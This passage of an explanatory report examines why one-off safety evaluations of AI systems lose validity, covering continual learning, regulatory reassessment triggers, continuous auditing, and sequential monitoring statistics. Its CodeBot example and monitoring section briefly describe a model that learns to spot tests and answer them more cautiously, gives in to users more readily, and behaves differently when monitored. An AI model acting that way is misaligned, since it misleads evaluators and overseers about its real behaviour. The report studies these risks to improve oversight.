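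New attack methods undermine tests of safeguards in a similar way. A filter that blocks all 200 attacks in a test may fail every time against a technique that someone publishes later. The old test provides no bound on that technique's success rate, because nobody had thought of it at the time of the test.

Once a model's weights are published, a user can easily confirm that they match the version that was tested, but the developer can't recall the copies or add a filter to them. For years afterwards, anyone can fine-tune the model, build better scaffolds or invent new attacks. A claim that the model lacks a capability therefore has to cover future elicitation methods as well as today's, which no test can do directly.

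### Systems that learn while people use them

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a language model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Freezing makes testing possible because the weights an institute examines are meant to be the ones users get. Under continual learning, the weights are not frozen and keep changing in response to use.

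The article's example is CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that updates its weights when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Over the next six months, its behavior changes without any attacker being involved. It talks to security researchers who have good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and it becomes better at exploiting those vulnerabilities. It also learns that users who object to a refusal are usually honest, so it gives in more often. It may learn to recognize formal, systematic questions as a test and answer those more cautiously.

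A model that keeps learning may learn from constant testing and get better at passing the tests. An evaluator could avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, but the result would apply only to that copy, and the live system would already be becoming different from it.

Slow drift is also easy to miss. Suppose CodeBot starts by refusing 90% of improper requests and the rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. After a month the rate has fallen 3 points, a gap that took about 600 paired items to detect reliably in the earlier example. A 200-item test every month would probably find no significant change from the month before. After six months the rate has fallen 18 points, which the same test would easily detect if the evaluator compared the result with the original one.

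The Initiative distinguishes continual learning, which changes a model's weights, from memory and document search, which don't. The difference matters a lot for repairs, because a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. It matters less for whether an approval still applies, because an agent's behavior can change after the test even if its weights don't. For example, an agent that keeps notes between sessions might record that its user dislikes being asked for confirmation, and stop asking.

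In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably still far off by the standards of AI progress. Since then, no leading developer appears to have released a frontier model whose weights change with each conversation. But some models are already retrained and replaced very quickly. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, reported in September 2025 that it was training its code-completion model on users' reactions to its suggestions and releasing new versions throughout the day. The model is narrow, and each version stays fixed while people use it, but an evaluator who took a week to test one version would be reporting on a version that Cursor had already replaced many times.

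Learning from users can also cause problems more slowly. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 had used ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra training signal, which OpenAI thought had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The mechanism resembles CodeBot's growing willingness to give in, except that OpenAI released the change as a single update and could restore the old version.

An approval can fail even while a model's weights stay frozen, because of new tools, new users or a new attack. The Initiative is therefore too generous in treating an evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next update.

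### What current rules count as a reason to reassess

Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The article sets no schedule for repeating an evaluation. A voluntary code of practice gives the details and is one way to comply. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them, including by recalling models, since August 2, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

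| Rule | What starts a new assessment or report | Who decides that a change is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A new model; a material change in the model or its use; a serious incident; better test methods; for the most capable models, six months | The provider, on "reasonable grounds" |
| California's SB 53 | A new frontier model, or a substantially modified one | The developer |
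| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | A new frontier model, or a change in deployment that makes an earlier report no longer apply | OpenAI |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to listing the assumptions behind an approval. Before release, a provider must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the provider must update the report. Other grounds for an update include further training, additional tools, more computing power at the time of use, new integrations into other products, and a serious incident or near miss, even one that involved only a similar model.

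The deadline for reassessment depends on what prompts it. A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish a full new assessment before putting the change on the market. If someone discovers a new attack, the provider only has to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time", and the model can stay on sale while it does so. Incident reports have firmer deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The AI Office may therefore learn of a failure long before it receives a new assessment.

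Providers also have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if it qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The exemption for unchanged models avoids paperwork that can take safety staff away from research to document a risk that hasn't changed. But it also weakens the schedule as a safeguard, because the providers that most need to reassess a model are those that haven't noticed a change, and they will believe they qualify for the exemption.

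The code also allows providers to reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Reuse saves a lot of work, but every reused result depends on the same assumptions as any other old approval. Providers should have to explain why each assumption still holds.

The code covers providers of models, not companies that build products on them, so its scope is narrower than its list of triggers suggests. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these obligations. A bank that connects a model to its payment system has no duty under the code to test the combination. The model's provider has to consider such uses but may not know about this one.

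The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and credit scoring. A substantial modification to one of these systems requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) makes an exception for changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment. The exception is sensible if the provider can predict what the system will learn, which CodeBot's developer couldn't have done.

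**California.** SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law largely lets companies decide what counts as "substantially modified", but large developers must explain how they decide in their published safety frameworks and review those frameworks at least once a year. A newly discovered attack on an unchanged model doesn't require a new report. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

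OpenAI's April 2025 framework gives examples of changes in deployment that could require a new assessment, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model or releasing its weights. It also covers small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. To notice such a gain, OpenAI has to run at least some tests on updates it expects to be minor. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, draws on the EU code and SB 53 and has a separate section on updates to model reports.

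Small updates can also add up. If ten updates each raise a model's success rate on a dangerous task by 1 point, a developer could honestly call each one immaterial and still end up with a model 10 points above the version it assessed. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addressed this by measuring changes from the last full assessment. It required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that includes better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The six-month rule was unusual because it applied even if the underlying model had stayed the same. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

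Under all of these rules, the developer first judges whether a change is material. This is practical because the developer knows about most changes before anyone else. But it also has an interest in the answer. Under the EU code, calling a planned update material delays its release until a full assessment is complete. A regulator can check the judgment later only if it learns of the update.

**Bills before Congress.** Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and when:

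- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Its sponsors announced an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and have since released a discussion draft.
- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing.
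- The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organizations, but sets no binding federal safety standards. The original July version included ongoing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

If an update to an approved model doesn't count as a new model, a license is a one-off approval with legal force, and developers would have a reason to ship improvements as updates. If every update counts, the regulator could face a stream of trivial applications. The SAFE AI Act has a real advantage here, because government evaluators working inside a company would be better able to notice which updates matter. However, most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which the best models' time horizons would grow 32-fold at the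 3.6-month doubling time that METR estimated in November.

### The case for a single test

A one-time test still provides the baseline for every later comparison. If model A scores 86% next spring, that figure alone can't show whether the model has become worse. An evaluator who knows that A scored 90% on the same 200 items can calculate that the 4-point fall is more than twice the standard error of the difference between two runs. The saved answers would also show which items A now gets wrong.

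For some systems, the premises hold for a long time. Suppose a company downloads an open model, checks its hash and runs it on its own computers to extract totals from invoices. The prompt is fixed, the invoices come from the same suppliers, and nobody outside can send the model instructions. Running the same test every week would mostly measure noise in the answers, about 1.2 points from one run to the next if the model resembles A. The company would do better to spend the money on a larger first test. A pinned version of a hosted model is a weaker case, because the customer has to trust the provider not to change it.

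The best argument for testing a model before release is that someone can still decide not to release it. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release before the public had come to depend on it. Withdrawing a product later breaks customers' software and may mean refunding them, so it usually requires stronger evidence of danger. Monitoring after release seldom forces such a decision, since each week's result may be only slightly worse than the last. If a model's weights are to be made public, refusal can work only before release.

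A test just before public release can come too late for some risks, because the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months. The SAFE AI Act would require testing earlier, before internal deployment. The model would probably change again before public release, however, and the evaluator would need to find out how much.

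## Deciding when and how to test again

Evaluators have to test a system again to find out how much it has changed. They can retest on a schedule, after each known change, or when something looks wrong in live use. The most detailed proposals of 2026 combine these approaches.

### Turning requirements into automatic checks

In January, ETSI, one of three officially recognized European standards organizations, published a method for assessing AI systems continuously. ETSI (2026) presents it as support for the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires once a high-risk system is in use, though the Act doesn't require this particular method. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* puts the usual gap between traditional audits at six to twelve months.

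Under ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), an organization takes six steps:

1. List the requirements that apply to the system, from laws, standards, contracts and internal policies.
2. Turn each requirement into metrics, with a unit, a justified threshold and a frequency of measurement.
3. Collect evidence automatically from logs, sampled outputs and test results.
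4. Compare the measurements with the thresholds, also automatically.
5. Report the results and update the system's status.
6. Fix any problem, and check the repair in the next cycle.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat. A new cycle can start on a set date, after an update, or in response to drift, falling performance or a security anomaly.

One of ETSI's examples is a fictional assistant that summarizes customer support tickets and might leak personal information. Its maker allows leaks in at most 0.5% of outputs and log entries, and scans for them every week and whenever it deploys a new version. One monthly report lists a leak rate of 0.3% and the system's status as "conformant".

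The report doesn't give the number of outputs scanned. If the firm found 3 leaks in 1,000, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 0.1% to 0.9%, so the true rate could easily exceed the limit. At the same measured rate, the firm would need to scan about 4,800 outputs to bring the upper end down to 0.5%. ETSI requires organizations to identify sources of uncertainty, including any AI in the testing tools, but in this example the pass mark applies only to the measured value. An organization that adopts the method should apply the pass mark to the upper end of the interval.

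In another example, a firm uses the population stability index to monitor drift in a sales forecasting model. For each category of input, the firm subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the result by ln(new share/old share). The index is the sum over all categories, and a value above 0.20 triggers an alarm. The earlier system answers 95% of routine questions and 70% of hard ones correctly. If hard questions rise from 10% to 25% of the total, the index is only 0.165, but accuracy falls from 92.5% to 88.8%, below the buyer's 90% requirement. The threshold should therefore depend on how much a shift affects the failure rate, not on a general rule of thumb.

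When the forecasting model exceeds its limit, the firm marks it "non-conformant (temporary)" and allows eight days for retraining. The example doesn't specify whether the client should rely on the forecasts in the meantime. A certificate should specify this in advance.

ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body could renew or revoke automatically based on a continuous stream of evidence. The provider supplies that stream and is responsible for its integrity, so the certification body sees only what the provider's instruments record.

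### Different schedules for different claims

Brundage and colleagues match the frequency of checks to how fast each part of a company changes:

| Pace of change | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Governance, safety culture, incident response | Deep review, for example once or twice a year |
| Occasional | Training runs, releases, serious incidents | A review each time |
| Fast | API behavior, configuration, how people use the system | Continuous automatic monitoring |

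Their certificates list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how people access the system. After a material change, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed it. Certificates can also have a time limit. It makes sense to use both, because a time limit also covers changes that nobody noticed, which wouldn't trigger a downgrade.

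The main difficulty is deciding which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditors have thresholds for this, while AI auditors have not agreed on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate. They also warn auditors against overreacting to small changes. Listing the triggers for retesting in the certificate at least prevents the company and the auditor from arguing about each update after it happens.

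### Reopening only part of an approval

Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful. *R-BED* proposes selective re-testing, in which a change reopens only the evidence it affects. Each piece of evidence has a record of the configuration tested, an expiry date and the components on which the result depends. The response then depends on the size of the change and the importance of the component:

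| Importance of the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Re-test | Evidence invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Re-test |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a re-test, which gives organizations a reason to keep good records.

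The paper applies these rules to an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. After a major change of model, the evidence that a server blocks oversized refunds becomes invalid. A monitoring drill needs only a review, and a test of how quickly staff detect problems is unaffected. The first result depends on judgment. Because the server is supposed to block oversized refunds whatever the model does, another evaluator might reasonably call the model "relevant" to that evidence instead of "critical", and the table would then require only a re-test.

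The rules also don't cover the accumulation of small patches. *R-BED* leaves each organization to set its own limit on these.

Reynolds's warning about chains of evidence also applies to partial re-tests. After several of them, an approval may rest on a filter tested with the old model and a new model tested without the filter. Both results can be sound without showing that the new model and the filter work together. A short test of the whole system after each partial re-test would reduce this risk.

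### Monitoring live use and repeating a test

When an evaluator repeats a test with the same items and settings, a large change in the score probably comes from the system. Repeating the test won't show whether people now use the system for something else, but monitoring real questions and attacks can. However, a rise in recorded failures could come from the system, its users or the way people report problems. Using both methods helps narrow down the cause. If failures rise in live use but the score on the old test stays the same, the use has probably changed.

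*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. One of the most basic obstacles to monitoring is the lack of an answer key, because correct answers in live use may arrive late, cost too much or never become available.

User reports are a poor substitute for testing again. Participants noted that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or respond only when they are unhappy. Suppose a system fails in 2% of 10,000 uses and users report one failure in 20. The company receives 10 reports. If users become twice as likely to report a failure, it receives 20, the same number as if the failure rate had doubled.

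Logs may also be scattered across several companies' systems, and privacy law or contracts can prevent the companies from sharing them. Many organizations have no agreed baseline or threshold for action. A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring. The experts consulted by Rao and colleagues had no settled answer on how often to monitor or what should prompt a new evaluation, and one remarked that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events". The report collects these experts' views, so it doesn't show how common each obstacle is.

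A poorly chosen metric may have little or no power to detect a change (*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, 2026). For example, a scanner for leaked personal data won't detect that a support assistant has started giving wrong refund advice.

### Detecting a rise from 2% to 4%

Suppose an evaluator approved a system with a 2% failure rate and wants to know if the rate has risen to 4%. A one-sided test is enough, because only a rise matters. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of trials is:

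*n* = (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96))² / 0.02² ≈ 390

In 390 trials, an unchanged system would fail about 8 times, and the evaluator should raise an alarm at 13 failures. A test with 200 trials would catch the rise in failure rate only about 55% of the time.

The figure of 390 assumes that the original rate was exactly 2%. But the evaluator estimated that rate from a test with its own sampling error, so the comparison needs about 900 trials in each round. If the approval test was smaller than that, a large re-test can't fully make up for it.

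For example, 18 failures in 900 trials give a rate of 2% with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 3.1%. An evaluator who treats 2% as exact may raise an alarm about a system that has failed 3% of the time all along. It is often more useful to test whether the system still meets its requirement, whatever its original rate was. If the requirement is a failure rate below 4%, the evaluator can renew the approval only when the upper end of the new interval is below 4%. In 900 trials, that allows at most 24 failures. A system with a true rate of 2% would pass this test about 93% of the time, and one with a true rate of 4% would pass about 2% of the time.

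### Checking every week without constant false alarms

An evaluator who runs a separate test each week, with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing changes. Dividing the 5% by 52 fixes this but makes each test much less likely to detect a real change. With 100 trials a week, it would take 8 failures in one week to trigger the alarm. A system that now fails 4% of the time would have that many failures in only about 5% of weeks, so detection would take 21 weeks on average.

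A sequential test keeps its false-alarm rate however often someone looks at the results. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that the failure rate is still 2%. The evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and updates it after every trial:

- After a failure, multiply it by 0.04/0.02, which is 2.
- After a success, multiply it by 0.96/0.98, which is about 0.98.

If the failure rate is still 2%, these bets are fair, because the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. So an evaluator who raises an alarm at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the failure rate was 4% from the start, the money reaches $20 after roughly 400 trials on average.

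This simple version is slow to detect a later rise. After six months at a 2% failure rate and 100 trials a week, the $1 has typically shrunk to less than a millionth of a dollar. If the rate then rises to 4%, the alarm takes about another 25 weeks. The evaluator can avoid this by dividing the $1 into 52 equal parts and starting a new series of bets with one part each week. The chance of a false alarm during the year is still at most 5%, but detection takes about 900 trials, or nine weeks, whenever the rise begins. This is faster than 21 weeks because the evidence carries over from one week to the next.

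*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. In its example, raising the alarm level from $20 to $100 cuts the false-alarm limit to 1% but adds about 200 trials, or two weeks, of delay.

The metric tracked also affects how long it takes to detect a change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the average risk since monitoring began. If a system fails 2% of the time for 50 weeks and 4% for the next ten, that average rises to only 2.3%.

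An evaluator can also keep a sequential alarm running when the model changes, but has to recalibrate it. In an experiment in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a small open model with 0.5 billion parameters replaced one with 1.5 billion. The false-alarm rate stayed at or below 1.4%, within its limit of 2.5%, and the default alarm still caught 88% to 89% of the cases with drift. But with settings tuned on the old model, the miss rate rose to 16.4%, above the target of 10%. Settings tuned on fresh data kept it at 9.9%.

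All these guarantees assume that trials are independent or that the method allows for their dependence. The betting example also assumes that the 2% baseline is right. An alarm should therefore lead to a full re-test rather than automatically end the approval.

### What repeated testing costs

A hundred trials a week is 5,200 a year. That is affordable for short questions with automatic grading. But the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Claude Fable 5, and 5,200 projects at that limit would cost $780,000 before grading. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very uncertainly, that a basic outside audit lasting from several weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. Audits with continuous access could cost several million dollars a year.

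False alarms take up staff time too. A company that tests 20 metrics every week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, can expect about 52 false alarms a year. If it also catches two real problems that year, only 2 of about 54 alarms are genuine, and staff may stop investigating alarms properly. The company could use sequential tests and reserve urgent alarms for a few serious failures. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes methods that respond only to shifts that harm performance, which would also save work.

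Outside evaluators can repeat a test through a public interface, but they usually need the developer's permission to see logs, internal versions or planned changes. A developer could withdraw that access when the results become embarrassing, so the certificate should lapse if access ends.

Repeated tests also expose secret items to the developer. If a weekly test runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives the same items 52 times a year and has many chances to tune the system to them, which would hasten saturation. Using 100 new items every week avoids this, but at $200 an item it would cost more than $1 million a year. Evaluators can reduce the cost by sampling live questions for the weekly check and saving the secret items for full re-tests.

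### Which designs have been tried

Developers already monitor live use of frontier models. Rao and colleagues mention Clio, a tool from Anthropic that finds patterns in how people use the company's models but can't reliably determine a user's intentions. Leading developers also run event-triggered reviews when they test new models before release.

Continuous outside assurance is mostly still a proposal. In January, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best existing AI audits reached only the basic level of their scale, and that its two highest levels were not yet feasible. Later that year, outsiders from METR had unusually deep access at Anthropic, but only for eleven weeks. The daily endpoint checks by Chauvin and colleagues were cheap, but they tested for any change in behavior, not specifically for a loss of safety.

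There seem to be no published trials of ETSI's full cycle or living certificate on a frontier model, and the examples in its specification are fictional. *R-BED* illustrates selective re-testing only with an invented example and states that nobody has validated the method. The statistics of sequential testing are well established, but the model-swap experiment used small open models. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that researchers had not yet applied such methods to evidence for governance decisions.

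### A sample certificate

An organization can use parts of these designs without waiting for a complete system. The certificate below is for an invented billing assistant and uses the figures worked out above. It expires after 180 days, the maximum *R-BED* suggests for systems that need fairly close monitoring.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Approved use** | Answering billing questions in English for one telephone company's customers, up to 2,000 a day |
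| **Claim** | The assistant gives a seriously wrong answer to fewer than 4% of questions |
| **Configuration** | Full model ID; hashes of the system prompt and filters; read-only access to accounts; document collection of November 20, 2026 |
| **Evidence** | 900 unrelated customer questions, chosen at random; one answer to each; two people graded every answer; 18 failures (2.0%) |
| **Uncertainty** | 95% Wilson interval of 1.3% to 3.1%, for similar questions and this configuration only; excludes errors that both graders missed |
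| **Not covered** | Deliberate attacks, other languages, payments, changes to accounts |
| **Issued and expires** | December 1, 2026; May 30, 2027 |
| **Weekly check** | People grade 100 random live answers; the sequential alarm has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year |
| **Triggers for a full re-test** | New model; permission to change accounts or make payments; sequential alarm; serious incident |
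| **Triggers for a partial re-test** | New prompt, filter or document collection; repeat the affected tests, plus a short test of the whole system |
| **Triggers for a review** | Hard questions exceed 15% of the total (10% in the test); more than 2,000 questions a day; fifth small change since the last full test; a new attack or a fault found in the test |
| **Status during a re-test** | "Under review"; staff approve each answer before it goes out; approval ends if there is no result within 14 days |
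| **Renewal** | At most 24 failures on 900 new questions |
| **Independence** | The telephone company paid for the test; the evaluator controls the text; the certificate lapses if the evaluator loses access |
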